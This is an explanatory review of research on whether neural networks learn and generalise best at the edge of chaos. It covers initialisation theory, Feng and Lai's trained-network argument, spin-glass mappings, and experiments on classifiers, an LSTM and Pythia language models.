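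In *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) argue for starting at the end of the edge where the bias variance is zero, which for tanh means a weight variance of 1. They show that this is the only practical starting point from which an extremely deep network can preserve which inputs were similar to each other. Elsewhere on the edge, any two inputs slowly become alike. At this end, the signal shrinks in proportion to 1/depth, but the similarity between two inputs settles at a value that depends on their initial similarity.

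Combette and colleagues proved that the neural tangent kernel then becomes proportional to this final similarity. This doesn't conflict with the similarity of one third that Xiao and colleagues found at the edge, because that calculation assumes a signal of steady, non-zero size. The kernel result explains how each phase can damage classification, since chaos separates inputs that share a label and order merges inputs with different labels.

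Preserving similarities perfectly isn't necessarily good, however. In a tanh network at this point, the variance after 100 layers is about 0.005, so a neuron's summed input is typically about 0.07, where tanh is almost a straight line. If the network's inputs are also small, the kernel is close to their cosine similarity, and the predictions become roughly a linear function of the rescaled inputs. Such a predictor could not learn to separate points inside a circle from points outside it unless an earlier layer had already transformed them. Combette and colleagues acknowledge that a network needs nonlinearity to build structure that its inputs lack, and leave the best compromise between nonlinearity and preserving similarities to future work.

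In tests of the theory on wide random networks with sine and tanh activations, the kernel and the similarities agreed almost perfectly when the weight matrices were orthogonal. With ordinary Gaussian weights, random fluctuations grew with the ratio of depth to width and weakened the agreement. For networks that are about as deep as they are wide, choosing the right variances isn't enough to control the kernel.

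Sine networks, which people use to represent an image or a physical field as a function of position, offer some practical support for starting at the boundary between order and chaos. Their original initialisation puts them in the chaotic phase, and PyTorch's default puts them in the ordered phase. Combette, Venaille and Pustelnik reported better results on a range of tasks when they started such networks at the boundary than in either phase, but the improvement could come from better training rather than better generalisation.

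### The best start depends on depth and on the target

In very deep plain networks, the best starting point has to be near the boundary between order and chaos, because training fails on the ordered side and generalisation fails on the chaotic side. The two failures begin at different depths, so the range of good starting points need not be centred on an exponent of zero. In Xiao and colleagues' theory, the limit on the ordered side is partly a limit on training time, since an ordered network that trains for long enough still generalises. Training a deep chaotic network for longer doesn't help, because its predictions for new inputs have already shrunk towards zero.

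Making an ordered network easier to train may reduce this advantage. Xiao and colleagues found that applying dropout just before the output keeps the condition number finite at any depth. Its effect resembles adding a constant to each input's similarity to itself. In the two-example calculation, adding 0.1 reduces the deep ordered network's condition number from 249 to 19, but also reduces the prediction from 0.5 to 0.04. This fits their broader conclusion that trainability and generalisation trade off against each other in very deep, wide networks.

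In networks of about ten layers, neither limit is severe, and the results do not show generalisation peaking at the boundary. Mingard and colleagues found that slightly ordered networks trained to zero error and generalised well on simple targets. They report broadly the same behaviour in networks with much smaller weights, well inside the ordered phase, so generalisation seems to vary little across that phase.

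The best starting exponent also depends on the target function. Averaged over all possible targets, all learners that fit the training data perform equally badly on the remaining inputs. A network that does better on simple targets because it favours simple functions must therefore do worse on others, and a more chaotic start would help with some targets. This is of limited practical use because those targets mostly lack the regularities that make learning possible.

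The main evidence here that generalisation peaks in the middle comes from Lesser and Chowdhury's mixtures of tanh and Swish neurons. They also report that mixing the two activation functions makes a network less prone to memorise wrong labels, which could improve test scores independently of the Lyapunov exponent. A fairer test would scale the weights instead of mixing activation functions, and would need to be repeated for targets of different complexity because the best starting phase also depends on the target.

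### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind language models, differ from the networks in the kernel calculations. They contain attention layers, in which each word's representation draws on those of other words, as well as skip connections and normalisation. Xiao and colleagues studied the last two in simpler networks but left attention to future work. They found that skip connections made the kernel grow exponentially with depth but did not change how the condition number behaved, and that normalisation could counter the growth. Combette and colleagues still list transformers among the extensions that remain to be done.

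In a transformer, the exponent can also change considerably after training starts. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) measured finite-time exponents in Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from throughout training. It tracked the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. The exponent averaged over all layers settled early in training, but the exponents of individual layers kept changing. An average measured at the start can therefore miss later changes in which layers amplify differences and which suppress them.

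## What is the argument that trained networks are best at the edge?

The mean-field and kernel theories concern a network's initial random weights, whereas Ling Feng, Lin Zhang and Choy Heng Lai proposed a theory about its trained weights. The theory locates the onset of chaos in repeated passes through a network, and holds that the network's output carries the most useful information about its input at that onset. The first version, *Optimal Machine Intelligence Near the Edge of Chaos* (Feng and Lai, 2019), relied on experiments and an analogy with the logistic map. The 2020 revision, which Molinaro and colleagues cite, added a formula for where chaos begins.

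### The threshold

Feed a network's last hidden layer, of N numbers, back in as its input. After many passes the state stays on an attractor, the set of states that the network keeps returning to. This may be a single resting state, a repeating cycle or a chaotic set. Feng and colleagues split each state on the attractor into a constant mean and a fluctuating part:

xₜ = m + sₜ

Chaos requires a fluctuation that sustains itself. While the fluctuation is small, one pass multiplies it by the Jacobian, so its new value in component i is the sum of Jᵢⱼsⱼ over all j. Squaring this sum gives squared terms, such as Jᵢ₁²s₁², and cross terms, such as 2Jᵢ₁Jᵢ₂s₁s₂. If the entries of the Jacobian behave like independent random numbers with mean zero, the cross terms are as often negative as positive and nearly cancel. Let v be the average squared fluctuation per component and ρ the Jacobian norm. Then

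vₜ₊₁ ≈ ρ²vₜ − c vₜ²

where the last term, with c positive, stands for the flattening of large fluctuations by the activation function. If ρ is below 1, v shrinks to zero and only the mean is left. If ρ is above 1, v settles at about (ρ² − 1)/c and the fluctuation never dies out. The threshold is a Jacobian norm of one.

This is nearly the calculation that gave the growth factor for random networks, whose weights are drawn independently. But a trained network's weights depend on each other because they were fitted to the same data.

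The calculation can fail badly when the entries are related. Suppose that N = 784 and every entry of the Jacobian is 10/784, or about 0.0128. This is the matrix from the discussion of estimators that stretches one direction tenfold, maps all the others to zero and has a norm of 0.36. If every input component fluctuates by 1, the variance equation keeps only the squared terms, which add up to about 0.13 for each output component, so it predicts that the fluctuation dies out. Each output component is actually 10, so its square is 100, and the cross terms that the equation omits contribute 99.87 of that.

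A milder structure causes the same error. Adding a matrix with a single eigenvalue of 5 to an independent random matrix with a norm of 0.9 gives a combined norm of about 0.92. This suggests an ordered network, but one direction grows fivefold per pass. The norm would reach one only if the added eigenvalue exceeded 12.

The weights of trained networks are not independent. Feng and Lai examined the weight matrix of a fully connected layer in several kinds of network. Its eigenvalues started out spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, as random-matrix theory predicts. During training, one real eigenvalue left the disc and became more and more negative, while the others spread outwards. The threshold may still be right for those networks, because the activation function also limits growth along the outlying direction. In simple networks, the norm put the boundary close to where the separation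 of two trajectories put it. But dependence between weights can still affect the threshold, so only a direct measurement can show whether the error is small in a given network.

### Cycles between rest and chaos

In the logistic map, the resting state becomes unstable when the slope there falls below −1, and the state then settles into alternating between two values. A network with many dimensions usually becomes unstable through a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation instead. Near the resting state, a pair of complex eigenvalues describes a motion that rotates by a fixed angle at each pass while spiralling in or out. When the absolute value of these eigenvalues passes 1, the resting state changes stability and a closed curve appears around it, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hopf bifurcation*.

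The state then moves around the curve. If each pass takes it one seventh of the way round, it repeats after seven passes. If the rotation is an irrational fraction of a turn, the state never repeats exactly, and the motion is quasi-periodic. Its Lyapunov exponent is zero, because two nearby states on the curve stay about the same distance apart.

This bifurcation is the likely one because most eigenvalues of a large random matrix are complex. Albers and Sprott's *Probability of local bifurcation type from a fixed point* applies the circular law, which states that the eigenvalues of a large matrix with independent random entries spread evenly over a disc, whose radius here equals the Jacobian norm. On average, only about √(2N/π) of the eigenvalues are real, or 22 out of 784, so the first to reach size 1 is probably a complex pair. In a very large network, the resting state also loses stability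 just as order ends, because the edge of the disc reaches size 1 when the norm does and many eigenvalues cross at once.

In a finite network, the two events occur at different settings. *A view of Neural Networks as dynamical systems* (2009), a review, describes how random tanh networks pass through quasi-periodic motion before becoming chaotic, over a range of settings that narrows as the network grows. Feng and colleagues find this range so narrow in high dimensions that they treat all of it as the edge of chaos.

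*Routes to chaos in high-dimensional dynamical systems*, Albers and Sprott's survey of about 500 random tanh networks, supports the first part of this account better than the second. The networks had 32 neurons and predicted one number from its previous 64 values. In a typical example, the resting state became unstable when the weights' scale reached 0.0135, and chaos began at 0.0528, almost four times higher. Between these points the motion was quasi-periodic or had a very long cycle, apart from a possible period doubling just before chaos, and the largest exponent stayed near zero for most of the range. This range may be much narrower in a layer with hundreds of outputs than in these single-output networks. Still, the largest exponent can be zero over a wide range of settings, most of them some distance from chaos.

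Trained networks may not follow this route. Albers and Sprott found that random matrices whose entries have a large positive mean are an exception to the rule about complex eigenvalues, because the mean produces a single large real one. The outlying eigenvalue that Feng and Lai saw is also real, but negative, and a negative real eigenvalue passing −1 leads to period doubling. After four epochs, the length of the state in their fully connected network cycled through four values, which they likened to the logistic map. The 2019 observation therefore fits period doubling more naturally than the bifurcation in the 2020 theory, although a quarter-turn rotation can also produce a cycle of four.

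### One tanh layer as a spin glass

The threshold has an exact formula for a network with one tanh layer, f(x) = tanh(Wx). It comes from the physics of spin glasses, magnetic materials whose atoms interact with random strengths. Some pairs of atoms tend to point the same way and others in opposite directions. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of 1975, every atom interacts with every other.

*Asymptotic Edge of Chaos as Guiding Principle for Neural Network Training* (2024) puts the weights of the network in place of these interactions. Let the weights have mean J₀/N and variance J²/N. The symbols J₀ and J are the physicists' names for two plain numbers, and J here is not the Jacobian. For a very wide layer, the average output m and the average squared output q satisfy

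m = E[tanh(h)] and q = E[tanh²(h)], with h = J₀m + J√q ζ

where ζ is a random number from the standard bell curve. Each entry of the Jacobian is a weight multiplied by the slope of tanh, which is 1 − tanh²(h). Setting the norm to one gives the boundary:

J² · E[(1 − tanh²(h))²] = 1

Physicists call this boundary the de Almeida–Thouless line, below which the model becomes a glass. If the mean weight is zero and J is less than 1, the only solution is m = q = 0. Every slope is then 1, so the norm is J, and chaos begins at J = 1. This point is the zero-bias end of the edge for random tanh networks, where the weight variance is 1.

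A positive mean weight moves the boundary, as bias does, because it pushes neurons onto flatter parts of tanh. At J₀ = 1.68, the equations give a boundary at J = 1.53.

The norm is a poor measure of how far a tanh layer is from this boundary on the chaotic side. The table lists solutions to the equations for a mean weight of zero.

| Weight scale J | Jacobian norm on the attractor | Exponent per pass |
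|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.02 | +0.02 |
| 1.6 | 1.09 | +0.08 |
| 2.0 | 1.17 | +0.16 |

Saturation cancels most of the effect of larger weights on the norm, as it did in random networks. A layer whose weights are 20 per cent too large therefore has a norm within 2 per cent of 1, and would probably appear to be at the edge when measured. ReLU has no flat upper part, so this doesn't carry over directly to the ReLU networks in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

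The mapping to spin glasses also has a limit. In a spin glass, any two atoms act on each other equally strongly, so the system has an energy and tends to settle into one of many low-energy arrangements. Weights in a network aren't symmetric, as *A view of Neural Networks as dynamical systems* points out, so the state can wander forever. The two models share a boundary but behave differently beyond it. *Asymptotic Edge of Chaos as Guiding Principle for Neural Network Training* (Feng, 2024), a talk on the paper of the same title, nevertheless equates the chaotic phase with the spin-glass phase.

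The talk uses the mapping to choose training settings. Each training update moves the weights partly at random, so J² grows as training goes on. An earlier conference abstract, *Asymptotic stability of the neural network and its generalization power*, likewise describes training as a random-walk-like diffusion towards chaos, which weight decay counteracts. Weight decay is a setting, λ, that pulls every weight towards zero at each update. Suppose that J² grows by A per epoch. With S training examples, batches of size B, learning rate η and a fraction α of each update carried over to the next, weight decay removes a fraction 4ηλS/((1 − α)B) of J² per epoch. The two balance at J² = 1 if

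λ = (1 − α)BA / (4ηS)

Feng gives this rule, which comes to about 0.00005 for the network in the talk. The rule replaces trial and error with a calculation, provided that networks perform best at J = 1.

### From cycle length to information

The argument for the edge is based on counting states. Suppose that repeated passes end in a cycle of L states. After a fixed, large number of passes, every input has reached one of these states, and which one depends on the input. The final state therefore shows only which of L groups the input belonged to, which is at most log₂ L bits of information. A single resting state gives 0 bits because all inputs end up there, while a cycle of 16 states gives up to 4 bits.

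The logistic map at r = 3.2, for example, settles into a cycle between two states, 0.513 and 0.799. After a large even number of steps, about 54 per cent of starting values between 0 and 1 are at the lower state and 46 per cent at the upper one. The output therefore carries 0.995 bits, close to the maximum of 1.

As r rises towards 3.57, the cycle doubles in length repeatedly and the information grows. Past the onset of chaos, a difference in the input too small to measure can decide the output, so knowing the input approximately no longer says much about where it will end up. To capture this loss, Feng and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into 500 bins and calculated the mutual information

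I = H(output) − H(output | input)

where H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. The second term is the uncertainty that remains about the output once the input's bin is known. It is close to zero for short cycles and large in chaos. Using 4 million starting values, they found that the information peaked at the onset of chaos.

Feng and Lai argue that a network in the ordered phase underfits because it has too few stable states to distinguish enough inputs. In the chaotic phase, it can match almost any set of training answers, but its output changes with tiny variations in the input, so it doesn't generalise to new data. On this view, networks are best at the edge because they have the most stable states there.

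The information calculation covers only the logistic map, and even there the peak isn't specific to chaos. Feng and colleagues report another local peak at r = 3, where the exponent is zero but no chaos is nearby. The state approaches its fixed point so slowly that after 200 steps it can still be up to about 0.017 away on either side, which spreads the outputs over some 17 bins. At r = 2.8, all the outputs would be in one bin. The 2019 version reports a similar peak near r = 3.45, about as high as the one at the onset of chaos.

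Feng and Lai discount these peaks because the intermediate states are sensitive to disturbance and so less useful. They may be right, but then high mutual information alone doesn't identify a good network. The extra peaks suggest that information survives wherever the exponent is zero because differences fade slowly there, as in the argument about memory in reservoirs. This explanation doesn't require counting stable states.

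The count also behaves differently in networks. In the tanh layer with a mean weight of zero, all inputs end at the same resting state whenever J is below 1, so the long-run information is 0 bits at both J = 0.5 and J = 0.99. Above 1, a very wide layer goes straight into chaos without passing through longer and longer cycles. A smaller network does have cycles in the band between rest and chaos, but a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation can produce a very long cycle, or motion that never repeats, right at the start of the band. *From Neuron to Neural Networks dynamics* describes how two rotations can then lock together as the gain rises, which turns the non-repeating motion back into a cycle. The cycle length L can therefore rise and fall across the band, and need not be greatest at the chaotic end.

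### From information to good predictions

A classifier has to throw information away. Telling ten kinds of clothing apart takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and almost everything else in a photograph is irrelevant. The map that returns its input unchanged has a Lyapunov exponent of zero and a Lipschitz constant of one. It loses no information, but it doesn't help with classification because the output layer still has to work from the raw pixels.

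The argument concerns the mutual information between input and output and doesn't involve the labels. In the logistic map at r = 3.2, the single bit records whether the input fell in a middle interval or in one of the nested strips on either side. That bit helps prediction only if the right answers follow the same strips. Training could make a network's states match the labels, but then the match would explain the good predictions, and a network with fewer, better-chosen states might do just as well.

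Feng and Lai partly anticipate this. They accept that a network exactly at the edge may not fit the data best, but argue that the number of states grows so quickly near the edge that the best setting must be very close to it. In the logistic map, a task needing 16 states requires r to be at least 3.564, only about 0.006 below the onset of chaos.

This reply depends on period doubling, and it is about r, not the exponent. At r ≈ 3.5667 the map has a stable cycle of 16 that passes through x = ½, where the slope is zero. One step from there wipes out any tiny difference, so the exponent is minus infinity. The map is therefore as ordered as a system can be, measured by the exponent, even though r is within about 0.003 of chaos. Even if the argument about the number of states is right, it doesn't predict that the best exponent is near zero.

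### A network is used once

An image classifier in ordinary use never reaches a cycle or a chaotic attractor, so the theory needs a reason why the classifier's long-run behaviour should affect its answers.

Feng and colleagues offer the toy network, which has 20 logistic-map layers, as evidence. As r changed, the information remaining after one pass was highly correlated with that remaining after ten. This is unsurprising because all 20 layers apply the same rule, so one pass is already 20 steps of the same dynamical system. At r = 3.2, a small distance from the cycle shrinks by a factor of about 100 million over those steps, so the network has nearly reached its long-run behaviour after the first pass. The fully connected network in their main experiment has two hidden layers with different weights, and its state after one pass can be far from its long-run behaviour.

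A tanh layer can have a strongly negative asymptotic exponent and still amplify differences between dim images in normal use, when each image passes through it once. If every weight is 10/N, where N is the number of inputs, the layer responds only to the average of its inputs. Two dim images with averages of 0.01 and 0.02 give outputs of about 0.10 and 0.20, so one pass makes the difference ten times larger. After three passes, both outputs are within a millionth of 1 and the difference has practically vanished.

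Feng and Lai found that the asymptotic exponent hardly depends on the input. Across 10,000 test images, the values for each network lay in a narrow range. This isn't guaranteed. *A view of Neural Networks as dynamical systems* maps regions in which a random network has two stable resting states, or a resting state alongside a chaotic attractor. In the second case, the starting point determines whether the exponent is negative or positive.

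Because the theory has these gaps, the case for the edge depends mainly on Feng and colleagues' observation that test loss was lowest near the threshold in several trained networks. Feng expects that complex architectures such as large language models have no formula for the edge of chaos, so keeping them at the edge would take engineering methods.

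## What have experiments on trained networks found?

Most of the evidence that trained networks generalise best at the edge of chaos comes from one group in Singapore. Feng and colleagues followed several image classifiers through training and recorded after each epoch whether repeated passes ended in order or in chaos. The group later ran experiments on a single tanh layer and on a recurrent network trained on film reviews. Researchers elsewhere have measured exponents in language models and used an exponent to control training, but they either measured something other than the input-to-output map or did not compare the exponent with performance on new data.

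### Small networks pass through the edge

Feng and colleagues used ReLU in all the networks they adapted for repeated passes, and trained them with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that sets a separate step size for each weight.

The simplest network, a multi-layer perceptron with hidden layers of 100 and 784 neurons, was trained on Fashion-MNIST for 20 epochs in ten separate runs. Early in training, repeated passes through the network settled into a single state. Later they led to cycles, then to chaos, and finally to values that grew without limit, which can happen because ReLU has no upper bound. The test loss was lowest at epoch 7, when the Jacobian norm was about one.

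A convolutional network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, also in ten runs, went through similar phases. Its test loss was lowest at epoch 5, again near a norm of one. After that, both networks overfitted as they moved deeper into chaos. Their test loss rose, and the gap between their training and test accuracy widened. Perceptrons of other shapes also had their lowest test loss near a norm of one.

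The optimum is a minimum in test loss. Test accuracy had almost stopped rising by epoch 7, at about 89 per cent for the perceptron, and levelled off with longer training. The minimum may therefore partly reflect the network's growing confidence in the same answers.

Feng and colleagues also multiplied all the weights of the perceptron from epoch 7 by various fractions. With small fractions, the network returned to a single resting state, and with larger ones it went through cycles of increasing length. This supports their reading that the trained network was close to the edge of chaos. Scaling the weights also changes the exponent without further training, but they did not report how well the scaled-down networks classified pictures.

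If the ReLU network had no thresholds, the copies would classify every picture as the original does, because scaling the weights would only rescale the outputs. Thresholds would make the copies differ somewhat.

### Deep networks approach the edge from chaos

The ResNets and DenseNets changed in the opposite direction. Feng and colleagues tracked the distance between two almost identical inputs after many passes. Early in training the distance stayed large, which indicates chaos. It shrank as test accuracy rose, then hovered around zero while the networks switched between rest, cycles and chaos from one epoch to the next. ResNets of 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers followed this pattern and ended with test accuracies between 88.7 and 89.0 per cent.

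These results are stronger evidence that training moves networks to the edge of chaos than that networks generalise best there. Test accuracy rises during the training of almost any network, so it will correlate with anything else that changes steadily. The ResNets also never stayed in the ordered phase for long, so the experiment can't show whether they would have generalised worse there.

The final distance shows whether a network is ordered or chaotic, but not how strongly. Jalan, Feng and colleagues also warn of this in their review. The shrinking distance therefore doesn't prove that the exponent was falling.

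A 40-layer DenseNet remained chaotic even after long training. When Feng and colleagues trained it again with a weight decay of 0.0001 and a dropout rate of 20 per cent, it reached the edge of chaos.

| Network | Phase late in training | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 20 layers | around the edge | 89.0% |
| DenseNet, 16 layers | around the edge | 88.5% |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | chaotic | 92.0% |
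| DenseNet, 40 layers, with weight decay and dropout | around the edge | 91.9% |

The last network had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy than the chaotic one, and Feng and colleagues conclude that overfitting goes with chaos. But moving the network to the edge barely changed its test accuracy, which fell by 0.1 points, so the gap can only have narrowed because training accuracy fell. The chaotic DenseNet had the highest test accuracy of all the networks they trained. This comparison doesn't show that chaos is harmless, because weight decay and dropout change much more than the phase. But it is the only case in these experiments where the same deep architecture ended in two different phases, and it doesn't support the idea that test accuracy peaks at the edge.

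### A tanh layer and its weight decay

*Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training* is the 2021 preprint of the 2024 paper that maps a tanh layer onto a spin glass. Lin Zhang, Feng and two coauthors trained a network with one hidden layer of 784 tanh neurons on 60,000 Fashion-MNIST images and tested it on another 10,000. The network's phase can be calculated from its weights alone. Because the mean weight stayed close to zero, the spin-glass formula puts the onset of chaos at a weight scale of J = 1.

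They started the network at J = 0.5, in the ordered phase. J² grew in proportion to the number of epochs until it reached 1, and more slowly after that. The test loss was lowest when J was about 1. In the ordered phase, J² grew per epoch by

A = D η / ((1 − α)B)

where η is the learning rate, B is the batch size, α is the momentum (the fraction of each update carried over to the next) and D is a constant that depends on the network and the data. The formula held for learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.1, batches of 4 to 512 pictures and momentum up to 0.95.

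This growth is hard to reconcile with the group's description elsewhere of training as a random walk into chaos. In a random walk, J² would grow in proportion to η². Lin Zhang and coauthors point this out and conclude that batch randomness isn't the main cause.

They then varied the weight decay, with ten runs for each strength. The network ended up in the chaotic phase with no weight decay and in the ordered phase with a weight decay of 0.0005. At 0.00009, J² levelled off at 1 and test accuracy was highest, whereas their formula had predicted 0.00005.

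The paper calls the predicted and observed values close, but they differ by a factor of almost two. Networks with a weight decay below 0.00009 became chaotic, so a network trained with the lower, predicted value would overshoot the edge of chaos. According to the formula, J² should have settled at 0.56 with a weight decay of 0.00009, not at 1. The error may arise because the formula takes the growth rate of J² from training without weight decay and assumes that weight decay doesn't affect it.

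This is the group's best evidence for an optimum at the edge. Changing the weight decay, rather than training for longer, moved the network across the edge, and accuracy was lower on both sides. However, the result could have another explanation. Weight decay usually works best at an intermediate strength, because too little allows overfitting and too much prevents the network from fitting the data. The best strength may simply have happened to give weights of size J = 1 in this network. The experiment used a single dataset, so it can't show whether the best size would still be J = 1 on a different one.

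### Could the match be a coincidence?

The Jacobian norm of the small networks rises steadily during training, while their test loss falls and then rises, so the norm could cross 1 near the test-loss minimum by chance. If the norm were equally likely to cross 1 at any of the first ten epochs, it would have a 30 per cent chance of crossing within one epoch of the minimum, whether the minimum is at epoch 5 or epoch 7.

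In several networks, the minimum coincided with a norm of about one, which makes pure chance less likely. But the small networks all used the same activation function and the same optimiser at its default learning rate, and each was trained on one of two small datasets. Something they share, other than the edge of chaos, could therefore explain the match in all of them.

The many training settings in the tanh experiment don't add independent evidence. Lin Zhang and coauthors found that changing the learning rate η, batch size B or momentum α mostly affects the speed of training. When they measured time in epochs multiplied by η/((1 − α)B), J² followed almost the same curve in the ordered phase whatever the settings, and the test loss was similar too. So if the minimum test loss coincides with J = 1 in one of these runs, it will do so in nearly all of them.

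Changing the starting weights would be more informative. The predicted weight decay of 0.00005 implies that D is about 12. With a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 32 and no momentum, J² would then grow by about 0.004 per epoch. A network that starts at J = 0.5 would reach the edge after about 200 epochs, and one that starts at J = 0.8 after about 100. If the edge determines the best stopping point, the minimum of the test loss should also move from about epoch 200 to 100. If the minimum stays where it was, the earlier match was a coincidence. The starting weights also affect which functions a tanh network prefers, so the comparison wouldn't perfectly isolate the effect of the edge, but it would take little compute.

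With 6,000 training pictures instead of 60,000, a network would normally begin to overfit after fewer updates, when its weights have grown less. The theory predicts that the test loss would still be lowest at a norm of one. A minimum at a norm of 0.7, for example, would count against the theory.

Wrong labels would be an even harder test of the edge theory. A network usually learns regular patterns before it memorises exceptions, so mislabelling a tenth of the training pictures should make the minimum come earlier. The norm might also rise faster, since memorising random exceptions probably requires a more sensitive function. For the theory to hold, these two effects would have to match at every level of label noise.

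The group's experiments did not include large modern models, and their image classifiers used images of at most 32 × 32 pixels. Developers often train large language models on most of their text only once or a few times, so the test loss may not rise during training. In that case, there would be no minimum for the edge of chaos to explain.

The most direct control would hold training fixed and vary only the exponent. A researcher could add a penalty to the loss that keeps the Jacobian norm near a chosen value, such as 0.5, 1 or 2, train every network to the same training loss and compare their test losses. This would work better in a network that forecasts a physical quantity than in Feng and colleagues' classifiers, because rescaling a classifier's layers could change its Jacobian norm without changing the classes it predicts.

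### A recurrent network that crosses the edge many times

A network that crosses the edge repeatedly gives more chances to compare the exponent with the test loss. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Descents in Deep Learning as a Sequence of Order-Chaos Transitions*, studied an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read. They trained it on 70 per cent of a set of 50,000 film reviews to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and tested it on the rest. The LSTM layer had only 60 outputs, and they trained it for 1,000 epochs, far longer than necessary.

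After every epoch, they ran the network on 500 test reviews and then for another 1,100 steps with blank input. They also ran a copy whose state they had altered slightly at the end of each review, and measured how far apart the two states ended up. They used the same kind of comparison to estimate a Lyapunov exponent over 1,000 steps.

This exponent describes how the network's memory evolves after the review ends. The network could still be ordered while it processes the review, because a changing input can suppress chaos. The exponent also doesn't measure how much the output would change if a word in the review were altered.

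In the main run, the network's final state was the same for nearly all reviews until about epoch 50. Between epochs 50 and 100 it took one of two values, and at epoch 114 it became chaotic. The test loss was also lowest at epoch 114, when the accuracy was 88.34 per cent. In two more runs with different random starts, the test loss was again lowest when the network first became chaotic, at epochs 190 and 120. This is better evidence than a single match, because the two events shifted together by as much as 76 epochs between runs. It doesn't rule out a common cause, since a network whose weights grow more slowly would probably reach both events later.

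After about epoch 500, the test loss went through eight cycles, each time climbing for many epochs and then dropping sharply within a single epoch. The distance between the two copies mostly rose and fell with it, so performance got worse as the network became more chaotic and recovered when it returned to order. Repeated jumps in the same epoch are unlikely to be a coincidence. But a sudden large change in the weights would alter both quantities at once, and Wei and colleagues accept that the optimiser may play a role.

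The exponent crosses zero again later in training, but the test loss at each of these crossings is higher than at epoch 114. This is a problem for the idea that a zero exponent makes a network generalise well. Wei and colleagues describe the later points as only local optima and note the contrast with the group's earlier work, which treated the edge itself as the best configuration.

Their explanation is that the first edge is the widest. They compare the LSTM with a map of a single number,

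k ← r k (1 − tanh k)

which first becomes chaotic at r ≈ 9 and then moves in and out of chaos many times as r increases. The approach to the first transition is slow, and the later ordered windows are narrow. Weights that grow during training act like an increasing r, so the network spends longest near the first edge and has the most time to find good weights there. They present this as a plausible parallel, not a derivation. A simpler account is that the network had already overfitted by epoch 500, and returning to the edge didn't undo the damage.

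Accuracy changed much less than the loss during the cycles. The swings in the loss came mainly from the roughly 75 of the 500 reviews that the network got wrong. As the network became more chaotic, it grew more confident in its wrong answers but did not make many more of them.

Some drops in the loss came without a visible return to order. During a smaller drop near epoch 650, none of Wei and colleagues' three indicators changed, which they attribute to chaos that dies out before the end of the measurement. In the two other runs, the distance fell only partway at the end of a cycle, and they suggest that the ordered windows were too narrow to catch with one measurement per epoch. Simple maps have such narrow windows, so this is possible, but the distance in those runs doesn't show the return to order that the theory requires.

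Wei and colleagues also trained ten small networks with a low learning rate and ten large ones with a high learning rate. The large networks went through 12 to 18 drops each, and the small ones went through none because they stayed mostly in the ordered phase. A network that never leaves the ordered phase must reach its lowest test loss there, so the test loss can have a minimum without the network crossing the edge of chaos. Showing that the edge itself helps would require comparing the best loss of such a network with that of an equally large network that does cross.

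### Exponents of trained language models

The group's claim that training moves networks towards the edge doesn't hold for two small language models. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Maor Farid measured finite-time exponents in the 70-million and 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia, which have 6 and 12 layers. He used eight 16-token prompts (a token is a word or piece of a word). The exponents describe how strongly the whole stack of layers stretches the most sensitive small change to the residual stream.

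In the smaller model, the exponent was 0.87 per layer before training and stayed between 1.11 and 1.18 from step 4,000 of 143,000 onwards. In the larger model, it rose from 0.45 to 0.58. Both models were therefore nominally chaotic from the start, and training moved their exponents further above zero.

The total stretch is almost the same in both models, about 200-fold before training and roughly 1,000-fold afterwards. The larger model has half the exponent because it spreads this stretch over twice as many layers.

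Part of the positive value may come from growth in the size of the residual stream, as in random ReLU networks with skip connections. Farid subtracted this growth when measuring individual layers, and the average over layers still rose from 0.75 to 2.32 in the smaller model and from 0.59 to 2.17 in the larger one.

The individual layers became much more sensitive during training, but the stack as a whole did not, because the directions that one layer stretched most became less aligned with those that the next layer stretched most. If these directions lined up perfectly, the logarithm of the total stretch would equal the sum of the layers' logarithms. In the larger model it was 52 per cent of that sum before training and 22 per cent afterwards. Multiplying the layers' strongest stretches would therefore greatly overestimate how chaotic a trained transformer is.

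Farid didn't compare the exponents with the models' test loss, so the measurements don't directly show where language models generalise best. The exponent of the whole stack was almost constant over the last 97 per cent of the smaller model's training, so it couldn't explain any improvement during that time.

When a language model writes, it also feeds its own output back in, one token at a time. This is the closest equivalent to the repeated passes in Feng and colleagues' experiments, which image classifiers don't make in normal use. Farid lists the exponent of this process as not yet measured.

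### Other kinds of criticality

Another line of research, which includes *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) and *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (2025), takes its notion of the critical point from avalanches of activity in the brain. The first paper applies equations for these avalanches to the activity that passes through deep networks. It distinguishes an absorbing phase, in which activity dies out, from an active phase, in which activity keeps going. According to the study, networks learn best between the two phases, but not exactly at the critical point, because their inputs drive them too strongly.

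In the 2025 study of brains and networks, researchers trained networks from different starting weights and compared predictors of how well they learned, which the experiments on Lyapunov exponents did not do. Susceptibility, in physics the strength of a system's response to a small outside push, was a better predictor than closeness to the critical point. In an idealised system without input, both would indicate the same setting. In a network with strong input they can differ, and the best setting is then slightly away from the critical point. Because the result concerns learning from different starting points, it bears more on the claim that networks should begin near the edge than on the claim that trained networks generalise best there.

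One method does use a Lyapunov exponent to improve performance on new data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization*, deal with networks that learn from one kind of picture, such as photographs, and then have to classify other kinds, such as paintings, cartoons and sketches. Their method, LEAwareSGD, follows a tiny change in the network's weights from one training update to the next and estimates the rate at which it grows or shrinks. Whenever this exponent rises, the method lowers the learning rate by the rule

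η ← η e^(−β Δ)

where Δ is the rise in the exponent and β is 0.1. A rise of 0.5 would cut the learning rate by about 5 per cent. The method never raises the learning rate again.

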